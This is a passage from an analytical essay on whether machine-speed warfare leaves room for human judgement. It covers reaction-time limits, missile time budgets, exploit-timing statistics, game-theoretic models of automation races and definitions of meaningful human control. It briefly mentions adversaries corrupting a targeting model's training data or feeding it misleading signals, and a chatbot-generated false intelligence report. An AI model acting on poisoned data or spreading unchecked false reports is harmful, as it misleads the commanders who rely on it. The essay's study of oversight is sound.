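*N* is the number of equally likely options, *T₀* is the time for sensing and moving, and *a* sets how steeply reaction time rises with more options. Hick used between two and ten lamps, each with its own key. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment and found that people gained information at about 5 bits a second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so each doubling of the options adds about 0.2 seconds, and going from two to eight adds about 0.4.

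The law may not hold for a trained crew. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites research in which having more options did not slow well-practised people. Psychologists also dispute the explanation for the law. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes Donald Laming's objection that people in these experiments respond to one signal at a time, so they cannot use the efficient coding that the theory of communication channels assumes. His objection does not challenge the measured slowing.

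These figures show people at their best. The simple test took about four minutes and the choice test about five, with a new signal every second or two. On watch, an operator may wait for hours while nothing happens. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s, because radar operators on long patrols were missing signs of submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) also cites evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do. Someone who supervises an automatic weapon that almost never fires is in this position, and may miss a signal however quick their reflexes are.

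Machines clearly outperform people at tasks that allow less than about half a second to respond or need many corrections every second. Trading programs and guns that shoot at missiles already work at these speeds. Most military decisions allow far more time.

### Missile time budgets

The time before a missile arrives is its distance divided by its speed. The cases below are illustrative and don't describe particular weapons. A ship's radar might not detect a sea-skimming missile until it is 25 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The crew has less time to decide than the missile takes to arrive, because an interceptor needs time to reach it. The table assumes an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, or 50 kilometres away in the hypersonic case. The last column uses Zheng and Meister's reading speed of 28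 to 45 characters a second and counts five characters to a word.

| Illustrative case | Time to impact | Time left to decide | Words a person could read in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 25 km | 83 s | 62 s | 350–550 |
| Missile at 900 m/s, seen at 25 km | 28 s | 17 s | 95–155 |
| Hypersonic weapon at 2 km/s, seen at 600 km | 300 s | 225 s | 1,250–2,000 |

People can react in time to all of these missiles. Even 17 seconds is about 30 times the average choice reaction time. That is long enough to press a button, but hardly long enough to question whether the object on the screen is really a missile.

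The number of missiles affects the time available for each decision more than their speed does. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together, one operator has about two seconds for each. Wang and Pinto also describe the psychological refractory period, a brief interval after one signal when a person is unable to respond to the next. A larger crew can divide the missiles, but its members then have to agree on who takes which.

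The hypersonic weapon leaves the most time of the three, although it is Raska's example of a task for machines. The commentary gives no distances or times for it. If the radar crew, the battery commander, a regional headquarters and a national authority each need one minute, the chain takes 240 seconds, 15 more than the defenders have. The missile would get through even though everyone in the chain can react, read and think quickly enough.

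The limit in this case is therefore organisational. A government could solve the problem by letting a machine fire or by letting the battery commander decide, which would cut the chain to two minutes and leave 105 seconds to spare. The need for speed is a reason to delegate the decision here, but it does not determine whether to delegate it to software or to a junior officer. Consultation is also the bottleneck in nuclear warning, where leaders may have only minutes.

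DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* makes a stronger claim, that hypersonic weapons compress engagements "from minutes to seconds". At 2 kilometres a second, this is true only if the defender detects the weapon late. Detection at 600 kilometres gives five minutes, and detection at 100 kilometres gives 50 seconds. Late detection is a realistic worry, since JAPCC (2025) describes these weapons as hard to find and track. It notes that hypersonic gliders have a small signature, although their high-altitude launch may be easier to spot than a hypersonic cruise missile's. But when detection is late, defenders lose most of their time because their sensors have a limited view, and a better-placed sensor would restore it.

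War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes threats that move "faster than human judgment". The time people have to judge a threat depends on when radar detects it as well as on its speed. In the table, a missile at 300 metres a second gives its target less than a third of the warning that the hypersonic weapon does, because the radar detects it much later.

### Taking in information

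Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements of human performance from the better part of a century and concluded that people work at about 10 bits a second. They start with an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles 10 bits a second. Other activities give results in the same range:

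| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Choosing a response to a lamp | 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (record in 2018) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" bits a second is thus a rough midpoint for figures that differ tenfold. Zheng and Meister care more about the contrast with the senses, which collect about a billion bits a second. That is 100 million times as much, so the tenfold spread hardly matters. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones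 that matter in a command post.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the figure of 10 bits a second counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. How hard a typist strikes the right key, for example, doesn't count. It is therefore misleading to compare the figure with the gigabits from a drone's camera, because that compares a person's conclusions with a machine's raw input. A machine's conclusions also contain little information. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, or about 10 bits a picture.

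Machines have the advantage because an armed force can run thousands of copies of a classifier at once, while a person follows one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. People can also hold only a few items in mind at once. George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan's later estimate was nearer four. A controller following 20 aircraft therefore has to rely on the screen to keep track of most of them.

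A direct link to the brain may not help much. Raska lists neural interfaces among the technologies changing warfare, but Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* is slightly more cautious about this because all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed equipment.

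The claim is plainly true of raw surveillance data, since an analyst would need 85 years to review one day of satellite imagery. But a commander seldom needs the raw data. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about blindness. Surgeons have tried to send camera images into patients' eyes through electrodes, with poor results, when a computer could tell the patient what is in the room and where. Sensor fusion and ranking software similarly reduce raw data to something an officer can easily take in, but the officer has no way to notice what the software left out.

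### Following the machine's reasoning

Filtering therefore shifts the difficulty from handling the amount of data to understanding why the software selected it. A person may have too little time to understand the selection, or the model may be too opaque for anyone to understand it even in a month. Raska writes about both problems. Slowing the machine down would solve only the lack of time.

Both problems contribute to what Raska calls the "digital fog of war", a phrase he used earlier in a November 2023 newspaper article about the war between Israel and Hamas. In the older fog of war, which soldiers associate with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, nobody can see events clearly. Raska attributes the digital version to the information systems themselves, because they produce so much information, so fast, with so little human involvement.

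In a hypothetical case, one model labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher. A second model uses that label to infer that an enemy battery is preparing to fire. A third uses that inference to raise the threat level and propose a strike. All three outputs depend on the first label, so their agreement is no extra evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, though the officer who sees them may well find it reassuring. If the vehicle is a wooden decoy, all three outputs are wrong, and more sensors feeding the same chain may only make them look more certain.

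Raska describes adversaries who feed false data into the orientation phase. He compares the effect to Boyd's spiral of confusion "in reverse", because a force with too many opaque systems can confuse itself. In his view, clarity then depends on whether people can question, audit and override what the machines produce.

Raska argues that the digital fog exists but does not measure it. His warning seems right for fast engagements. In 17 seconds a person can read about a paragraph, which is not enough time to trace where a label came from. In slower work, whether the warning holds depends on the ratio of outputs to reviewers. The planning tools in DASH 2 produced roughly 300 solutions per problem in an hour. No staff could have followed the reasoning behind all of them, though the problems did not require that many.

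*Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (Kallberg, 2018) treats the opponent's loss of understanding as a way to win. Jan Kallberg wrote this short research note on conflict in computer networks at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. He argues that an attacker who keeps accelerating will eventually pass a "comprehension barrier," beyond which only one side still understands what is happening. The slower side cannot observe accurately, because attacks are anonymous and their targets can change or vanish. Without accurate observation it cannot orient itself, so its decisions have no bearing on events. Kallberg wants to eliminate the opponent's OODA loop, which goes further than Boyd's aim of getting inside it.

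Kallberg also says that human deliberation is the first of the slower side's defences to fail, followed directly by pre-authorisation and machine learning. This matters because limits set in advance are the usual answer to the shortage of time, and they too can stop working if the situation no longer resembles the one they were written for. In his account, the speed at which the barrier lies depends on both sides' technology and organisation. He thinks a rigid command culture built on fear could make even a technically competent force slower than a less advanced but more agile one.

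Kallberg says that the faster side keeps full awareness and can act as if the war were proceeding normally, but the people on that side have the same reaction times and narrow attention as their enemies. If the exchange is too fast for the defenders to comprehend, it is presumably too fast for the attackers as well, and only their software can keep up. Kallberg assumes that the attackers stay in control and does not explain how. The note makes a plausible case that speed can leave an opponent unable to follow events, but a much weaker one that the faster side will be able to follow them. It contains no data or worked case, and Kallberg presents its ideas as still under development.

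### Machines that outran people decades ago

A sceptic can reply that machines already acted faster than people could decades ago. American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since about 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, determines whether they threaten the ship, and fires. It works over roughly the last two kilometres of a missile's approach, which a missile at 900 metres a second covers in 2.2 seconds, and it has to keep correcting its aim throughout, which no sailor could do by hand in that time.

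Aegis, the radar and weapons-control system that entered American service in 1983, has several modes. Crews can make each firing decision themselves, or they can set criteria in advance, such as speed, height and direction, and let the system fire missiles at anything that meets them unless someone intervenes. A crew that makes the decision itself can still get it wrong, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes did when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

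Raska's own account supports the sceptic on reaction time. The commentary lists autonomous responses in missile defence under the present stage of the OODA loop, so the future stage cannot be new just because machines react faster than people.

The usual view is that armed forces are now handing a wider range of judgements to machines. Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, uses radar to measure whether an object is flying fast towards the ship. Its designers could write that rule down, engineers can test it, and a captain can learn it before sailing. Newer software helps determine whether a building is a military target, which of 50 vehicles matters most, or what an enemy commander intends. Radar cannot measure intent, and when a model infers it from patterns in old data, there may be no rule for the captain to learn.

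This answer is convincing, but it also weakens the case for some of the new systems. Navies automated Phalanx because they had two seconds to react. A staff selecting buildings for tomorrow's strikes has hours, so it cannot justify automation the same way. It may have other good reasons to use AI, such as too few analysts or too much video, but those are reasons to have AI help with the searching, and a person still has time to make the judgement.

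### Which claim holds for which task

The table applies the four claims to different kinds of military work. Its entries are judgements based on the figures above, since no experiment has compared all these tasks. The row on computer networks has the weakest support because it relies mainly on the speed of computers and on Kallberg's reasoning.

| Task | Too fast to react? | Too much to take in? | Too little time to follow the reasoning? | No time to consult? |
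|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in the last seconds | Yes | In a mass attack | Yes, though crews can study simple rules beforehand | Yes |
| Missile defence at long range | No | In a mass attack | Often | Often, above the local commander |
| First response to an attack on computer networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching surveillance data | No | Yes | Only if outputs outrun reviewers | No |
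| Selecting targets for planned strikes | No | Yes, for the raw data | Only if outputs outrun reviewers | No |
| Judging an enemy's intentions | No | Sometimes | Depends on the crisis; an opaque model may defeat any amount of time | Depends on the crisis |

A target that is about to move falls between two of these rows. The rocket launcher that needs ten minutes to pack up gives one commander time to think and perhaps call a lawyer, but doesn't give allies time to confer.

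When the software produces more than reviewers can check, commanders have some control over the limit. They can add reviewers, ask for 20 proposed targets a day instead of 200, or accept a slower campaign. But they can't give themselves more time to respond to a missile that is two kilometres from the ship.

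## The argument that the faster side wins

A commander who accepts a slower campaign in exchange for better judgement is assuming that the enemy will allow it. Advocates of machine-speed warfare think this assumption is dangerous. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The side with the shorter decision cycle gains a decisive advantage.
- Once software does the rest of the work, human approval is the slowest step.
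- A rival will remove that step.
- Each side must therefore remove it too, or lose.

The Cipher Brief's May 2026 opinion article makes the case most forcefully. It argues that a force that waits for a person to decide is orders of magnitude slower than an opponent that does not. According to the article, a human review that seemed prudent in 2020 can now be "the step that ensures we lose" in some operations.

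The article limits this claim to cases where the gap in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It argues that people should keep making most decisions in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Its claims about rivals are less careful. It asserts at the start, without evidence, that they are moving towards machine speed faster than its own side, but later says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling". The conclusion that everyone must automate depends on the first, stronger claim.

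### The cyber case and its source

The article starts with computer networks, where mistakes put fewer lives directly at risk than they do with missiles. When someone discloses a software flaw, attackers try to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, while defenders try to install a patch. According to the article, the average time from disclosure to the first observed exploit fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. It forecasts that the average will fall to one hour before the end of 2026 and to one minute by 2028. AI tools have begun to write patches as well as find flaws, but a person still reviews each patch before anyone installs it. The article argues that this review takes too long if attackers need only minutes.

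The figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Its methods page, *The Signatories*, defines the time to exploit as the date of the first confirmed attack minus the date on which the US National Vulnerability Database published the flaw. The Clock counts only flaws with a confirmed attack, about 3,500 of the 235,000 published since 2018, or 1.5 per cent. Its average therefore does not show how long a typical flaw goes unexploited.

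The same page describes a more important bias. Recently published flaws have had little time for slow attacks to appear, which lowers the latest averages. Suppose ten flaws are published on the same day, and attackers first use them after 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 60, 120, 300, 500 and 900 days. The true average is 193 days. Anyone who calculates it after a month sees only the first five attacks and gets an average of just under 10 days, which is 95 per cent lower even though the attackers are no faster.

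The early figures may also be too high. The most detailed criticism is *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post by Jericho (2026), who works on VulnDB, a commercial database of flaws. Hardly anyone tracked attacks systematically in 2018, so records are thin. Database entries can also appear long after the public learned of a flaw, which can make an ordinary attack look like a zero-day, one that comes before disclosure. For 2024, the Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89. Jericho has an interest in this comparison, but a gap that large shows how much the result depends on whose dates one uses.

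The forecast of one minute needs even more caution. In an earlier description of its method, Zero Day Clock fitted an exponential curve to the median time for each year:

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

TTE is the time to exploit, *a* is its value in 2018, and *b* sets how steeply it falls. A curve like this eventually crosses every threshold above zero, so it gives a date for one minute or one second whether or not attackers can move that fast. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* reports medians of 771 days for 2018 and 84 for 2021. A curve through those two points reaches one day in 2027 and one minute in about 2037. A forecast of one minute by 2028 therefore depends on a much steeper fall since 2021, and the data for some of those years are still missing slow attacks. The sources behind 81 per cent of the Clock's attack dates also record only the day, so they cannot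 show a one-minute gap. The forecasts vary too, as Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives 2027 for the one-hour mark.

The downward trend is probably real, because Google's researchers also find one. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks start, on average, before a patch is available. The two measures are not identical, but Google's starting point is a twelfth of the Clock's, so the fall in its data is much smaller.

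### Whether approval is the slowest step

Negative times weaken the case for removing the human reviewer. If attackers use a flaw a week before the patch exists, removing the reviewer would not stop them, because there is no patch to approve yet. In the Clock's 2026 data, 68 per cent of the flaws had a confirmed attack on or before the day of disclosure. Quicker approval would help with the rest, but for the majority a defender would need AI that finds the flaw and writes the fix before the attacker strikes. The Cipher Brief describes tools that are starting to do this, and with those tools the reviewer could become the bottleneck.

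Detection is often much slower than approval. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in the cases it handled in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Taking ten minutes to approve a response would add about 0.05 per cent to that time. However, long-term spying and North Korean IT workers drove much of the increase, and other attackers move quickly. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the time between one group breaking into a network and handing its access to another has shrunk from hours to 22 seconds, so a ten-minute approval would come too late to prevent the handover.

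War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calculates that the widely reported pace of 1,000 American strikes in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran left about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true if one person handled every target in turn. Ten people working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each, and staff who prepared the list weeks earlier would have much longer. The figure measures how many decisions a headquarters has to process, which can certainly overwhelm it, but it does not show that any one strike was waiting for approval. In a long-range strike, as the worked example of cycle time showed, the weapon's flight can take longer than the commander's decision.

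### What the Korean air war can support

The belief that a shorter cycle is decisive owes much to the air war over Korea and the Sabres' inflated kill ratio. Robinson also reports a 1985 criticism by Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer. Kross put the ratio at 4.9 to 1 up to December 1952, while Soviet pilots were flying with the North Koreans, and at 20 to 1 in the war's last six months, after they had left. Both figures are probably too high, but the increase again suggests that the ratio depended on the opposing pilots rather than the Sabre's design. The Americans also had many more Sabres by then. Boyd arrived in March 1953 and flew 29 missions in these unusually favourable conditions.

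Comparing only Sabre and MiG losses also leaves out the MiGs' main task, which was to intercept bombers. A pilot could do that while avoiding the Sabres altogether. Robinson cites the historian Michael Napier, who compared losses across all types of aircraft and found near parity between Soviet fighters and those of the United Nations Command. So even where Sabre pilots won dogfights by completing their loops faster, those wins did not decide the air war. Robinson still considers the loop useful for pilots but no longer thinks it explains the results in Korea.

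Erich Hartmann, the German fighter pilot whose 352 official victories are the highest total on record, offers a contrast. His cycle in the Second World War was see, decide, attack, break away. If the enemy had already seen him, he took what he called a coffee break, pulling off to wait for a better chance. He had learned this from an older pilot whose wounded arm made hard turns painful, and who attacked only when he could achieve surprise. Hartmann also regarded dogfighting as a waste of time. His record shows that a very successful pilot could win by choosing when to fight instead of by out-turning his opponents, though one pilot's record cannot prove that patience beats speed.

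Owen Daniels makes the same point about timing in his JAPCC article. A force can run its loop so quickly that it loses track of what the adversary is doing and acts before doing so would help most. He also doubts that a model of two similar aircraft scales up to a whole war. A large force contains many interdependent loops running at different speeds, and an error in one can spread to others. Anyone who talks of outpacing the enemy's loop also assumes that the enemy thinks as we do and wants the same things, which was not true of the MiG pilots.

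Speed is still useful. If two pilots have equal skill and the same aim, the one in the quicker aircraft has the advantage. But the argument for removing human approval depends on the stronger claim that speed outweighs whatever judgement a force loses to get it.

### Prediction and judgement

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that automation makes human judgement more important. He starts from Boyd's emphasis on orientation. A trained model finds patterns in past data and extends them to new cases. This works for satellite navigation or supply, where the future resembles the past. In war the data is often sparse or manipulated, and the enemy tries to change the rules. People can work out the best explanation for something they have never seen before, whereas a model may keep pursuing a goal that no longer fits the situation.

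Johnson draws on the work of Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who separate prediction from judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the object on the radar is a missile. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that when machines make prediction easy, judgement becomes more valuable, because someone still has to decide what the predictions are for.

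A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model gives a probability *p* that an object is a missile. Let *M* be the cost of failing to fire at a real missile, and *F* the cost of shooting down something harmless. Firing is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew should fire when *p* is above 0.5. If shooting down an airliner (*F*) is nine times as bad as letting the missile through (*M*), the crew should fire only when *p* is above 0.9. Better sensors and software improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot supply *F* and *M*, which are political and moral weights.

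In missile defence a captain can often set the weights before sailing, because the choice is much the same each time. *War on the Rocks* describes a case where nobody can set them in advance. A commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site, and a strike would be lawful. He is also in touch with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A faster model might find the compound sooner, but its data would not include the value of the ceasefire talks.

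Johnson also rejects the common compromise of automating small tactical decisions and leaving strategy to people. The strike on the compound would be a tactical act that ends a peace negotiation. He quotes Boyd's warning that the faster rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the whole system loses cohesion. On this view, a unit that acts in seconds can outpace the strategy it is supposed to serve.

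Johnson's case rests on theory rather than experiments, and some of it is dated. He wrote before large language models entered military planning, and he treats several abilities as permanently human. In DASH 3, the US Air Force's planning experiment, the best software outperformed people on problems outside their usual training. This counts against his claim that machines cope badly with novelty, though someone had briefed the software on the problem beforehand. His point about values holds up better. But even if he is right that human judgement is needed more, someone facing a missile may still have only 17 seconds to use it.

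### Acting quickly on false information

An opponent does not have to be faster if it can choose what the faster side sees. In the worked example, a fully automated cycle took 18 seconds and an all-human one took 30 minutes. If the enemy built a decoy rocket launcher that would fool any observer for five minutes, the automated force could complete 16 cycles in that time and fire a missile in each. The all-human force would still be checking its reports when the decoy stopped being convincing. It would also miss a real launcher that left after five minutes, so a slower cycle is not always better. But the shorter the cycle, the less time the enemy needs to maintain a deception.

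Daniels warns that compromised observation does more damage when there is pressure to act quickly. Johnson lists ways to compromise it, including corrupting a model's training data and feeding the model misleading signals.

An American near miss in the spring of 2026 shows that false information can set off a military operation without any enemy deception. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and intercepted signals and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence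 report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. Still, the incident bears on the argument for speed. AI shortened the path from raw intelligence to a finished report, but it also made a wrong answer look checked, which probably helped it spread. The late check that prevented the boarding is the sort of delay that a faster cycle would cut. And if a chatbot can produce such a report by accident, a rival might be able to cause one by planting a false cargo list.

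### When a late decision is worthless

The best reply to all these doubts is that in some tasks a correct decision has no value if it comes too late. For example, a crew gains nothing by correctly identifying a missile just after it hits. The value of a decision method is roughly the chance that its decision is right multiplied by the chance that it comes in time.

Suppose a machine is right about 90 per cent of incoming missiles and always in time, while a crew is right about 99 per cent but in time for only half. The machine stops 90 missiles in a hundred and the crew 49 or 50. Give the crew a few more minutes, so that it is always in time, and it stops 99. The same crew and the same machine have changed places because the warning time changed. (The sum leaves out the harm of firing at something innocent, which would count against whichever side makes more of those mistakes.)

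Armed forces accepted this reasoning long ago for weapons such as Phalanx. The gun is meant to stop an object that is already attacking, so automating it does not hand over the choice of whom to attack.

The same reasoning applies to some cyber defence. If an intruder will pass on access in 22 seconds, software that disconnects the affected computer immediately is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. Someone can reconnect an office computer an hour later with little harm done. Installing an unreviewed patch on a hospital's systems is riskier, because a bad patch can break the software it was meant to protect. The case for removing human approval is therefore strongest where time is very short and a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse. Lethal strikes on people or buildings rarely meet the second condition.

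### A game of automation

The claim that a rival will remove human approval, and so force everyone else to do the same, can be modeled as a game between two rival states, A and B. Each can either restrain itself (keep human approval) or automate. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

| | B restrains | B automates |
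|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. A does better by automating in both cases, and so does B, which makes automation the dominant strategy for each. Both sides therefore end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. The argument for speed assumes this game, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

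Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 2.5, because errors cost more than expected or speed gains less.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A automates | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to restrain if B restrains, since 3 is greater than 2.5, but still prefers to automate if B automates. Mutual restraint is now stable, as mutual automation still is, because neither side gains by switching alone. Which outcome the two states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

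How much trust does restraint need? Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will restrain, and let *u* be the payoff from automating alone. Restraint gives A an expected 3q + 1(1 − q), and automation gives uq + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when

q > 1 / (4 − u)

If *u*, the value of automating alone, is 2.5, A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it makes sense for A to do the same. If *u* is 2, A needs to be just over half sure. If *u* is 3 or more, no degree of confidence is enough. Evidence that automating alone has drawbacks or achieves less than expected therefore lowers how sure A must be.

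The two sides may have different payoffs. Suppose B would get 2.5 from automating alone, but A would get 4. A then automates regardless of what B does. B would have preferred mutual restraint, but it automates too, because it gets 2 if both sides automate and 1 if only A does. A government that has concluded speed is overrated may still automate if it thinks its rival disagrees.

The other payoffs matter too. If a restrained force could withstand an automated one well enough to get 2.2 instead of 1, then with *u* at 2.5, restraint would be its best choice whatever its rival did. Cyber defenders have practical ways to withstand automated attacks better. The Zero Day Clock's organisers recommend safer programming languages, security features that are on by default, and systems that owners can wipe and restore easily, according to Tom's Hardware. These measures reduce what a fast attacker can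 gain without requiring defenders to match its speed. And if mutual automation were worth less than 1, because automated forces might escalate a crisis by accident, automation would no longer be the dominant strategy even in the original game.

### Which game is real

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they probably differ from task to task. Automating missile defence in the last seconds before impact helps a side whatever its rival does, but the pressure to automate comes from the incoming missile, whether or not a person approved its launch. One navy's automatic guns also do little to make its rival less safe. The gain from being the only side to automate the choice of targets is much less certain.

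The war with Iran is the best recent evidence that AI helps an attacker strike many targets quickly. It is weak evidence of how a contest between equals would go, because Iran could not respond in kind. The war also shows how deadly errors can be. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that a strike on an elementary school in Minab on the war's first day killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and that outdated data in the Maven targeting system was the likely cause. Palantir responded by adding a check to the software, which now reviews its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

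*War on the Rocks* describes another drawback for democracies. It accepts that the competitive case for automation may be right as far as it goes, but argues that allied support and consent at home depend on visible restraint. A lawful strike can do more harm than good if it splits a coalition. These drawbacks lower *u* more for some governments than for others. A state that answers to no voters and cares little about deaths abroad could leave most of these drawbacks out of its payoff, which might produce the lopsided version of the game.

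What each side expects from automation may matter as much as what automation delivers, and the evidence about these expectations mostly supports the dilemma. Johnson cites researchers writing in the Chinese military's official newspaper who expect AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons, and an American plan to make the decision cycle faster than an adversary's. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to speed up military AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes him. Ynet attributes the hurry partly to fear of falling behind China. Such documents give each government a reason to lower its estimate of *q*, though they do not prove that either will remove human approval from lethal decisions.

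In 2024, however, the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Both governments evidently believed that launching faster than the other side was not worth the risk of a machine's mistake. The statement does not cover conventional strikes, where mistakes do less harm and both militaries see more to gain from speed.

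## What meaningful human control requires

Even when people make the decision, we still have to specify what they must be able to do. An officer who approves a target without any chance to examine it has formally made the decision. We need to define meaningful human control before we can judge whether machine speed prevents it.

### Where the term comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. British ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The note said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

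Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Such control would need three things:

- information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects
- a positive action by a person to start the attack
- accountability for the outcome

The group also argued that setting a mission's parameters is not enough, since someone would set them for even the most autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

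The word "meaningful" is vague on purpose. Article 36 (2016) describes it as a sign that governments still have to define how much control is necessary. The paper starts from the premises that most people would not accept a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without real awareness, does not have control either.

As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that the phrase may now mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a navy that has tested an automatic gun and can switch it off controls the weapon, even if nobody considers each shot.

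### Two accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light goes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human has fired it, but that person has no idea what it will hit. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but he is in control because he combines the readings with what he knows about the weapon, the target and the situation.

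They draw three components of control from a range of such cases. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions. Operators must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Finally, the weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

This standard is deliberately modest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of aborting an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, whose stones could not be recalled after launch. They are right that a definition no war has met is of little use. But they based their own definition on weapons already in uncontroversial use, so it is poorly suited to showing that an accepted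 practice lacks control.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its account from the philosophy of free will and sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, so its behaviour would change if the facts changed in a way that mattered morally. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a targeting model that learned to recognise rocket launchers by their camouflage nets could mistake a farmer's haystack under a net for a launcher, however well the model had scored in tests.

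Tracing means that the system's acts lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and an approval button alone isn't enough to meet either one. Human control also doesn't make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why a court could convict her.

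### What the person at the approval step needs

Tracking suggests a simple test for any approval step: would the outcome have been different if the proposal had been wrong? Suppose software proposes to strike a barracks that has since become a clinic. The reviewer will stop the strike only if evidence of the clinic is available, there is time to look at it, the reviewer recognises what it means, and the refusal holds. The reviewer therefore needs information, time, competence and authority. The chance of stopping a wrong proposal is the product of the four:

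P(stop) = P(information) × P(time) × P(competence) × P(authority)

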